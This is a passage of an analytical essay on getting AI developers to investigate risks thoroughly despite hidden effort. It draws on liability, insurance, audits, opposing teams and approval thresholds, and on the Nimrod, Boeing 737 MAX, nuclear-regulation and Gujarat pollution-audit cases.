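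Suppose the developer in the example owns 1,000, ten times what approval is worth, and *h* is 10%. Its expected penalty cannot exceed 100, however much it legally owes. That equals the value of approval, so investigating gains it nothing and still costs 10. Liability could work fairly well for AI harms that are traceable and smaller than the responsible company's assets. A catastrophe would probably exceed any developer's assets, and damage beyond those assets would not affect its decision.

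Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule. Taking proper care then removes an injurer's liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. If a developer that had run both rounds were free of liability, an *hL* of about 134 would be enough in the example, down from 204. But a court would have to work out afterwards how many rounds the developer ran. Courts can demand internal documents and testimony that an overseer may never see, but even those may not show how thorough the work was.

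Another remedy is to bar anyone whose assets fall below a set level from taking part, a rule Shavell (2005) studied in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The rule keeps out those who would take the least care, but also some whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. The rule does not make those who qualify more careful. An asset requirement for AI would mostly exclude small developers and leave the largest ones with the incentives they already have.

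### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for risks larger than their own assets, because the insurer covers the loss and charges for it in advance. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to lose only $1,000, whereas $500,000 of cover costs $5,000.

How insurance affects care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. If it can, a customer who cuts the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves $500 in premiums, whereas without insurance the same cut would save $100 in expected liability. If it cannot, careful and careless customers pay the same premium. Insurance then weakens the incentive to take care, both because the insurer bears the loss and because paying the premium leaves the customer with less to lose. Compulsory insurance can then be worse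 than an asset requirement.

The same happens in the two-round example. Suppose *hL* is 300 and the developer buys full cover at a fair price. An insurer that can see the rounds charges 60 if there were none and 9.6 if there were two. The developer investigates, because doing both rounds saves it 50.4 in premium and skipping them gains it only 26.8. An insurer that can't see the rounds has to charge the same either way, so the developer again gains 26.8 by skipping them. The insurer then has the same problem as the overseer, although it has its own money at stake and can make inspection a condition of cover.

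*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this reasoning to the companies building the most capable AI models. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Insurers can monitor customers, price each one's risk separately, refuse cover, or decline to pay a customer who broke the policy's terms. They have also funded safety research and enforced private safety codes. But critics of regulation by insurance have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win market share, and others that encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information.

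Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, expects a broad insurance mandate to do less good than a narrow one. The narrow mandate Trout prefers would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, and would bar each developer from relying on an insurer it owns outright. The market is unlikely to produce this without government intervention.

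A mutual of this kind would have good reason to inspect its members, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. But an insurer has limited assets, and premiums can reflect losses only up to the amount the policy covers, so a developer still would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurer. The insurer would also have few past losses to learn from, which would make it hard to know what kind of investigation deserves a discount.

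### Random audits

An audit can expose missing effort before anyone is hurt. Suppose there is no liability, and the overseer audits a random 10% of developers that claim to have run both rounds. Skipping both rounds gains the developer 26.8, so the expected fine for a false claim must exceed that. With a 10% chance of an audit, the fine itself must exceed 268.

This fine is 2.7 times the value of approval, while the liability penalty was more than 20 times that value when *h* was 10%, so a developer is much more likely to be able to pay the fine. The fine also works just as well if the harm would be impossible to trace or too large for anyone to compensate.

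The calculation assumes that an audit always recognises a false claim and never condemns a true one. With mistakes, the condition becomes

(chance of an audit) × (chance of catching a false claim − chance of condemning a true one) × fine > 26.8

If auditors catch half of false claims and wrongly reject a tenth of true ones, the fine has to exceed 670. Honest developers would then pay an average of 6.7 each because of the auditors' errors. If auditors reject true claims as often as false ones, no fine is large enough.

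Partial cheating may also be harder to catch than complete neglect. A developer that runs one round and reports two gains only 9.8, but if an audit has a 30% chance of noticing the missing round, deterring this takes a fine of about 327. That is more than the 268 needed to deter a developer from skipping both rounds if an audit always detects it.

Auditors could probably use an AI developer's logs, staff time records and computing bills to tell whether a test took place. They would have more trouble judging how hard a red team tried, since a half-hearted team can record the same hours. Fines would therefore encourage the effort that auditors can verify, and developers might cut back on the rest.

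### Paying someone to argue the other side

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why hiring two biased investigators can be better than hiring one neutral one. Suppose an overseer wants evidence both for and against a proposal, cannot see how hard anyone searches, and can base rewards only on the final decision. A neutral investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the decision unchanged, as does one who finds nothing, so the overseer cannot reward hard work without also rewarding idleness. An advocate who is paid when the decision goes one way has a clear reason to search for evidence on that side. Advocates may hide unhelpful evidence, so the overseer relies on the opposing advocate to find it.

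AI developers already argue for approval, since they profit from it, but they usually face no opponent of similar strength. Clymer and colleagues propose filling this gap with a "risk case". They suggest several rounds of exchanges and discussion in person, modelled on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration. Regulators would fund expert teams so that at least as much skilled effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. They propose this because safety cases often leave out important threats, and reviewers who read only the safety case may not notice.

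Funding a team does not guarantee that it works hard, because its effort is hidden as well. Paying for results is the obvious remedy, but the size of the reward depends on how well the developer has already searched. Suppose the opposing team can also run a round for 5, with the same 60% chance of catching a danger:

| Clean rounds the developer really ran | Chance that the opposing team finds a danger | Reward needed to make its round worthwhile |
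|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 42 |
| 1 | 5.5% | 92 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 217 |

A reward of 100 would make it worthwhile for the team to search the poorly examined models but not the well-examined ones. This would be efficient if the team could tell them apart, but it sees only the developer's report. If it believes that most developers are diligent, it stops searching, and developers can then safely do less. If the second team instead waits for the first to report, the overseer can adjust the reward to what the first team found, but the decision then takes longer or is based on less information.

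An opposing team also does not, by itself, make the developer investigate. Suppose the team runs one round on every model and blocks approval if it finds a danger. The developer earns 88 if it leaves the search to the opposing team and 71.3 if it first runs two rounds of its own. It needs another reason to look, such as a fine whenever the opposing team finds a danger that the developer missed. In the example, a fine above about 240 makes both rounds worthwhile for the developer. The fine works like liability, but it applies before release, so nobody has to be harmed first. Even a diligent developer would pay it 1.9% of the time, through bad luck.

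Feakins and colleagues object that defence authorities rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Clymer and colleagues discuss them only briefly. The original purpose weakens the objection, because rejecting a replacement for the safety case is different from rejecting a second document written by an independent opponent. The incentive argument depends on that opponent, since a developer that renames its own document a risk case has no more reason to look for danger than before. Still, the rejection means that AI developers would have little experience from other industries to draw on. The opposing team would also need access to the model, which the developer controls, and somebody would have to decide which of the team's findings count as real dangers.

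### Paying the auditors

Rewards for finding danger can also fail because they work too well. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which AI companies must hire private auditors, who choose whether to invest in good detection methods. The companies can see which auditors are good, but the government paying the auditors cannot. Skipping safety work lets a company develop its system faster, so many companies skip it unless they face a good auditor.

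In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy whatever works for others, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they caught had a negligible effect on safety. Companies behave safely when they see a good auditor, so that auditor catches nobody and earns no bounties. It then stops investing in good auditing, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back if the government discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. Good auditors then earn money for deterring misconduct even when they find none. In the model, good auditing costs 1 more than bad auditing, so a payment slightly above 1 is enough to encourage it. Many auditors invested in good auditing under this scheme, which reduced unsafe behaviour, although some auditors lapsed when companies had been safe for a while. The scheme worked less well with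 bounties added, and also when the AI market was concentrated in about ten companies, which is closer to the number that build the most capable models.

The scheme assumes that the government eventually learns about the misses. If only one miss in ten is discovered, the payment has to be above 10 instead of 1, because a bad auditor usually keeps its money. A government can check a pollution auditor by measuring the same chimney again, as researchers did in an experiment in Gujarat, India, but checking an AI auditor may mean repeating a long and expensive investigation. If the government relies on incidents alone, an auditor that overlooks a rare catastrophic risk could keep collecting payments for years.

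The companies also have to know which auditors are good, because that knowledge deters them. But a developer that can identify the good auditors may prefer a bad one, and Bova et al. expect that companies allowed to negotiate fees would probably pay more to auditors who judge them favourably.

### Standards that let someone else do less

Overseers can also require a minimum level of safety and let companies decide how to reach it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a general developer and a specialist who adapts the developer's AI model. The two share revenue, both can add safety, and safer products earn more. In this setup, whether a weak requirement makes the product less safe depends on which company has to meet it.

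Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in 4, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. The results are:

| Rule | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Final product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
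| General developer must add 1.5, and final product must reach 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

If a weak standard applies only to the specialist, the general developer stops spending on safety because it knows the specialist has to make up the difference. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.8. Stronger standards on both companies raise safety to 3 and make both better off, because neither can leave the work to the other.

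The model assumes that the regulator can measure safety and strictly enforces the standard. A regulator can't do either for effort it can't see, but a developer would still be tempted to rely on others. It may investigate less if it knows that its customers, an auditor or an opposing team will also have to look, just as the developer facing an opposing team did better by skipping its own rounds. The model's third result also depends on customers paying more for safety, which is doubtful when the harm would fall mostly on other people.

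### Approval rules that deter bad applicants

Some developers may already suspect that their model is dangerous and hope that it passes anyway. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, asks how a regulator can keep such applicants away. As in the theory of Hossain and colleagues, applicants know how good their products are and the regulator announces its standard in advance. Applicants with bad products stay away if

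(chance that a bad product passes) < (cost of the trial) ÷ (value of approval)

The regulator can therefore use the ratio on the right, instead of the customary 5%, as a principled limit on its error rate. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, estimates this limit at around 15% for an average Phase III clinical trial, the large trial that usually comes before a drug's approval.

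In the two-round example, the trial costs 10 and approval is worth 100, so the limit is 10%. A dangerous model passes two rounds 16% of the time, so a developer that knew its model was dangerous would still apply, gaining 6 on average. If the overseer required three rounds, the chance of passing would fall to 6.4% and the cost rise to 15. The same developer would then expect to lose 8.6 and would not apply, while a developer with a safe model would still gain 85 after paying for the trial.

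If approval were worth 1,000, the overseer would need five rounds. The increase is this modest only if each round has an independent chance of catching the danger. If one dangerous model in twenty could pass every known test, applying with a dangerous model would be worth at least 50 on average, and the required rounds would have to cost more than that, even if they revealed little. For a leading AI model, the limit on the error rate would be very low, and nobody knows whether current evaluations could meet it.

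Applicants can also spread the cost of one study over several claims. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, argues that the regulator should then set a stricter threshold for each claim to the extent that research costs are fixed, meaning that they don't depend on the number of claims. If all costs are fixed, one suitable rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of claims, so a 10% limit across twenty claims becomes 0.5% for each. If costs rise in proportion to the number of claims, no correction is necessary. AI evaluations are probably closer to the fixed-cost case, because once a developer has built the testing software, running it for another proposed use may cost little.

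Tetenov's rule suits a regulator that faces an almost unlimited supply of bad proposals. Anyone can invent thousands of worthless educational reforms, and a lenient test would let some through by luck. Only a few companies can build a leading AI model, so an overseer with a reasonable estimate of the risk might do better with a different threshold. Tetenov also considers applicants who are unsure how good their product is. If trial results are normally distributed, this kind of test still protects the regulator against the worst case.

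The rule still requires evidence of effort, because applicants must submit credible data and proof that they paid for the trial. A developer that can write a clean report without running any tests pays nothing and always passes, so no threshold will deter it. An application fee would not solve this. It would discourage developers for whom approval is worth less than the fee, but a developer with a dangerous model would pay the same fee as one with a safe model.

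## What accident inquiries found about safety cases in other industries

After a serious accident, an inquiry can go through a company's records, question its staff, and compare the safety document with the work behind it, which a reviewer usually can't do. Two accident histories are especially useful here, those of a British military aircraft whose safety case passed every check and an American airliner whose regulator left much of the analysis to the manufacturer.

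### How safety cases entered British regulation

British law has required safety cases for nuclear sites since 1965, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the British military air safety regulator's guide for operators. Most other industries followed detailed rules, which regulators wrote after accidents and struggled to keep up to date. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals instead, and high-risk industries increasingly used safety cases to show that they had met those goals.

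On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and his recommendations resulted in 1992 regulations that required safety cases offshore. Cullen called a safety case "the means by which the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". He also wanted it to be part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. An operator has little reason to disguise a weak investigation unless somebody else's approval depends on the document.

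Witnesses told Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that rail companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases, and that the main purpose was to satisfy the rules. A former inspector of railways complained that auditors chased "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave recalled this evidence in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) because he had found much the same in the Royal Air Force.

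### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to find out why, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The fire started in a "dry bay", a compartment next to a fuel tank, which contained a duct carrying engine air at about 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached the duct, while an earlier Board of Inquiry had thought a leaking fuel coupling equally likely. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod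 Crash*. On either account, a very hot duct ran through a place where fuel could collect. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created that danger, and the safety case was the best chance to find it.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's executive summary, which describes how that chance was missed. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

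BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both. Many of the unfinished entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not tell its customer how much was left.

The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project. The team signed off BAE's work without reading its reports carefully, then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent someone who had not been briefed well enough to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

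Nobody involved seems to have expected to find anything. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and the people working on the safety case assumed that it was "safe anyway". Someone who believes that will see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. The 30 years were evidence of safety, but weaker evidence for a fleet that was getting older, leaking more and flying more demanding missions.

The ministry's team also had to deal with years of reorganisation and a target of cutting the logistics organisation's costs by 20%, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review. In 1998 an airworthiness team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought the pressure on the leaders of the ministry's team partly explained their neglect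 of the safety case but did not excuse it. The Review found similar causes behind NASA's loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists "success-engendered optimism" among the causes the two organisations shared.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly, and apologised.

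The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. An overseer who judged effort by time and money would have thought it a serious investigation. Haddon-Cave found that consultants sometimes made military safety cases long to justify their invoices, so a long document could be a bad sign.

### What a careful reviewer could have seen

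The Military Aviation Authority goes through the errors in the Nimrod safety case one by one. They differ a good deal in how much work a reviewer would have needed to do to find them:

| In the safety case | In reality | How a reviewer could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of hazards were "Open". | The analysis was unfinished. | Read the reports. |
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area. | The area had no such system. | Look at the aircraft or its drawings. |
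| The hot duct was in use only during engine start. | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning. | Ask the aircrew. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, and some ducting had none. | Inspect an aircraft. |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006. | Check the maintenance records. |
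| No mention of fuel from a nearby valve running back into the bay. | Fuel from that valve had re-entered the fuselage on earlier flights. | Search past incidents for ways that fuel could reach the duct. |

A reviewer could have rejected the safety case just by reading the reports. With 40% of the hazards open, a reviewer who checked five at random would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one open hazard.

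Unlike the earlier errors, the next few would have looked fine on the page. A sentence about a fire suppression system reassures the reader and may discourage further thought about fire. Only somebody who knew the aircraft could tell that the system didn't exist. Staff at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, could probably have corrected several of these statements, but they had no part in writing the safety case and few knew there was one. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site.

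Checking the leak rate required some arithmetic as well as the records. If the figure covered all the couplings on an aircraft, 30 leaks a year would imply 30 million flying hours a year, equivalent to more than 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night.

The last row comes closest to the problem of hidden effort in AI. The people who wrote the safety case had missed the connection between the valve and the duct, so the case contained no false statement about the valve for a reviewer to check.

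Other industries have similar tell-tale signs. Pennington, who chaired the inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of *E. coli* in South Wales that infected 157 people, found that the responsible butcher's food safety plan made physically impossible claims about how fast meat would cool. Officials who inspected his business missed them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, describes subtler signs. In some poor safety cases, expert judgement nearly always favours the existing design. Others leave a difficult problem to a future plan with no firm date, or make an assumption early and treat it as a fact later.

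These signs are useful as long as authors leave them in. BAE hid the scale of the unfinished work at the meetings, but its reports still marked the hazards as open. If BAE had closed each hazard with a confident sentence, a reader would have had much less evidence that work was unfinished.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a bad reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, flight control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

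American regulators do not require a British-style safety case for airliners. The manufacturer prepares safety assessments for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can authorise some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegated much of the 737 MAX work to Boeing in this way, including the assessment that covered MCAS.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended the system to lower speeds and allowed it to move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2020) reported that Boeing did not send certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who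 decided how much training pilots would need told the inspectors they had not known.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation regulators, found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. An FAA engineer could read one of these documents carefully and still not learn how powerful the system had become.

Boeing tested how pilots would react if MCAS activated by mistake, but its simulation reproduced only the movement of the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) pointed out that a real sensor failure would also set off several other warnings at once, which Boeing had not simulated. Like an AI evaluation with weak elicitation, the test was too easy to reveal the danger.

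Boeing also had a worrying simulator result that it did not share with the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and had described the outcome as "catastrophic".

The employees who acted for the FAA might have passed on such information, since they worked inside Boeing and could see work that an outside reader could not. But this access did not make them free to report what they saw. Boeing paid them, and in a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

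In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA. Such a requirement could have led Boeing to disclose the changes to MCAS and the ten-second result, but it would not by itself have made Boeing run the realistic simulator test that it never ran.

The 737 MAX case shows the limits of document review more clearly than the Nimrod case does. The Nimrod's reviewers had reports showing that the work was incomplete, but the documents the FAA's engineers received did not describe the expanded system, so they could not have found it by reading more closely.

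### Does the format itself encourage bias?

Haddon-Cave found a culture he called "paper safety", in which people produced documents instead of making the equipment safer. He thought safety cases had themselves become dangerous because they reassured people who should have been worried, but he called them invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them, write them in-house with help from aircrew and maintainers, and make them much shorter.

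Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount evidence against it. Because engineers writing a safety case have to argue that their system is safe, she expects them to collect supporting evidence and stop asking what could go wrong. A reviewer who follows a well-made argument may develop the same bias. Leveson thinks engineers should try to show that the system is *unsafe*, which is the purpose of traditional hazard analysis.

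The Nimrod case fits this argument well but doesn't prove it, because the belief that the aircraft was safe came from its flying record, and BAE's engineers might have done an equally poor hazard analysis if the document hadn't been called a safety case. Leveson's remedy also changes the engineers' task but leaves their incentives the same. An engineer whose employer loses money if a hazard is real still has a reason not to search hard for it.

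Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, accepted many of the criticisms and blamed bad practice. His 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, as summarised by the Military Aviation Authority, describes several traps, including the "apologetic" safety case. In this trap, engineers start writing the safety case only after they have finished the design, discover a problem that would cost too much to fix, and write the best excuse they can. If they had started earlier, they could still have changed the design.

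Another trap is that organisations train people to write safety cases but neglect the skills needed to criticise them. Kelly thought a safety case regime could work only if somebody was able to challenge the claims and assumptions. He also warned that when every safety case in an industry starts to look the same, the authors may be fitting their systems to a format that has passed before.

The same dispute has arisen over AI. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people think less clearly about risk, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk from the start of development onwards. They say Greenblatt has rediscovered the old complaint about paper safety, and that his objection applies to arguments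 developers put together just before release.

In their sketch of the longer process, the developer keeps a hazard log, a running list of dangers and what it has done about each. For the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the log might start with the dangerous material in the training data, then cover the training meant to make the model refuse such requests and the extra safeguards for when that training fails. Finally, a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

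This answers Greenblatt's point about what developers should be doing, but an outsider still can't tell from it whether they have done it. The Nimrod project also tracked its hazards, and many stayed open. An early start does help a reviewer in one way, because it leaves dated records of design changes and abandoned ideas. A believable history like that would be harder for a company to invent afterwards than a single report.

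Neither side has much systematic evidence. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical research on whether safety cases work, partly because severe accidents are too rare to provide much data, although most practitioners consider them effective. Practitioners have the most experience with safety cases, but their judgment may be biased because they make their living from them.

Accident reports can't show how well a poor safety case predicts an accident. An inquiry spends years reconstructing the safety case of an aircraft that crashed, and nobody does the same for aircraft that didn't. Haddon-Cave found the faults of the Nimrod safety case in military safety cases generally, and nuclear inspectors have seen many of them too, mostly in systems that never had a disaster. A poor safety case may therefore be a good sign that somebody did little work but a weak predictor of an accident.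 Investigators also know which hazard turned out to matter, whereas a reviewer of the Nimrod safety case in 2004 would have seen that hazard, H73, as one entry in a long list.

### How Britain's nuclear regulator looks behind the document

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has tried to learn from the Nimrod accident, and it tells inspectors in its guide to read the relevant chapters of the Nimrod Review. A company needs a licence to run a nuclear site, and the licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The company also has to justify construction, commissioning, modifications and decommissioning, and to review its safety cases periodically. The regulator therefore sees the argument develop over years. Its assessment of the general design alone ran from 2007 to 2012 for the reactors now under construction at Hinkley Point.

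According to ONR's published assessment reports, assessing a whole safety case is seldom possible or necessary, so inspectors sample the areas where they are most likely to find weaknesses. They trace a claim through the argument to the evidence that supports it.

Inspectors can also check a claim in the safety case against the plant itself. If a safety case depends on a valve closing within two seconds, the company has to turn that into a requirement for the plant, with a schedule for testing and maintenance. The guide tells inspectors to seek assurance that the company has identified every such requirement and that they can trace each one to the plant. An inspector who did this for the Nimrod's fire suppression system would have discovered that it did not exist.

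When inspectors keep finding the same kinds of error in the material they sample, they are supposed to find out what is wrong with how the company produces its safety cases. Correcting only those errors is not enough, because the rest of the material probably contains more.

Suppose a safety case makes 100 claims and an inspector checks ten at random. If 20 of the claims are unsupported, the inspector has a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is unsupported, the chance is 10%. Choosing the sample well improves these odds, but a hazard that the writers never thought of won't be among the 100 claims. Sampling is much better at exposing general neglect than at finding a single serious omission, so inspectors also need to know enough about reactors to ask what is missing.

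ONR can do this because it has legal powers, specialist staff and a physical plant to visit. A reviewer of an AI safety case could do part of this by choosing a few claims and asking for the transcripts, prompts and staff records behind them. But a nuclear company that refuses to show its inspector the evidence may not get permission to operate, while most AI developers can release a model without a reviewer's consent.

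## Experiments on auditors' incentives and on persuasive writing

Accident inquiries can explain what went wrong in one case, but showing what would have happened under different rules requires experiments. One of the most informative experiments involved auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Other studies examine what readers can learn from a document once writing well takes little effort, and how well people and language models find flaws in an argument.

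### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and water. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up readings. The regulator knew the reports were generally unreliable, so it gave them little more than a formal check.

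The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They chose about half at random (233) for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
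4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported in the two groups.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, but repeat measurements showed that only 41% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

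The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain why average pollution fell without a clear rise in compliance, since plants just over the limit had little reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

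The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that they helped. But the payments alone probably did not make honest work more profitable than inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visiting a plant and taking and analysing samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees. An honest auditor on the top rate kept 26,500 after these costs, while one who invented the readings and was on the bottom rate kept 35,000. Auditors under the new system had also reported more pollution than those under the old one in the first year, when accuracy did not affect their pay. They probably feared losing future work or their official certification once somebody was repeating their measurements.

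### Which parts would work for AI reviewers

Each part of the Gujarat system has a possible equivalent in the review of AI safety cases:

| In Gujarat | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The overseer chooses the reviewer. | Few reviewers are qualified, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Developers pay into a fund that pays reviewers. | Somebody has to estimate what a good review costs. |
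| Repeat measurements | A second team repeats part of the work. | Test scores are repeatable, but open-ended searches are much less so. |
| Pay for accuracy | Reviewers earn more if the second team agrees with them. | Two honest teams may find different dangers. |

The first two changes carry over best to AI because they only alter who chooses and pays the reviewer, which would remove the reviewer's reason to please the developer. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, far more than an overseer is likely to find for the most capable AI models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to spend a lot of time learning about a client, as in financial accounting. Longer assignments would make sense for AI too.

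Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because two people can measure pollution in the same place with the same equipment. Some AI evidence, such as a benchmark score, can be checked in a similar way, since a second team that reruns the benchmark with the same model version, tasks and settings should get about the same score. An open-ended search that found nothing produces no measurement to repeat, so the second team has to search again.

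A second search for dangers reveals much less about a reviewer than a repeat measurement revealed about an auditor in Gujarat, where the repeat was a useful check whether the plant was clean or dirty. The two-round example shows the difference. Suppose half of all reviewers run one honest round, the other half do nothing, and all of them report no danger unless they found one. A second team then runs its own round. It finds a danger in 12% of the models that idle reviewers passed, so 88% of idle reviewers go undetected. It also finds dangers that some honest reviewers missed, and these honest reviewers make up 29% of all reviewers whose missed dangers are found.

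The regulator in Gujarat also had power over the plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of them. Even so, roughly 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit, and under the old system those plants seem to have included especially dirty ones. A better review system for AI would do little about a developer that could avoid review.

### When a document can show effort

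Even if nobody can repeat the developer's search for risks, the safety case might still show that it took place, provided the case is hard to write without searching. The economist Michael Spence set out the general idea, called costly signalling, in 1973. An employer who cannot observe ability can still learn something from a qualification if able people find it easier to earn, because then only they find it worth the effort.

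In the two-round example, a developer that skips the investigation gains 26.8. Suppose the overseer now approves only safety cases with convincing details of the search, such as failed attempts and surprising results. A developer that investigated already has these details, while one that didn't must invent them at a cost of *f*. Its expected gain falls from 100 to 100 − *f*, compared with 73.2 for a developer that investigated. The document therefore encourages investigation only if

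*f* > 26.8

If approval were worth 1,000 instead of 100, *f* would have to exceed 178, because the developer would have more to lose from finding a danger.

Reviewers learn little about how hard a developer looked for risks from money or effort that a careless developer would also spend. An expensive safety case can still rest on a poor investigation, as the one for the Nimrod aircraft did. The useful parts of a document are those that would be much harder to write without having done the investigation, and language models may be making those parts easier to make up.

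### Job applications before and after AI writing tools

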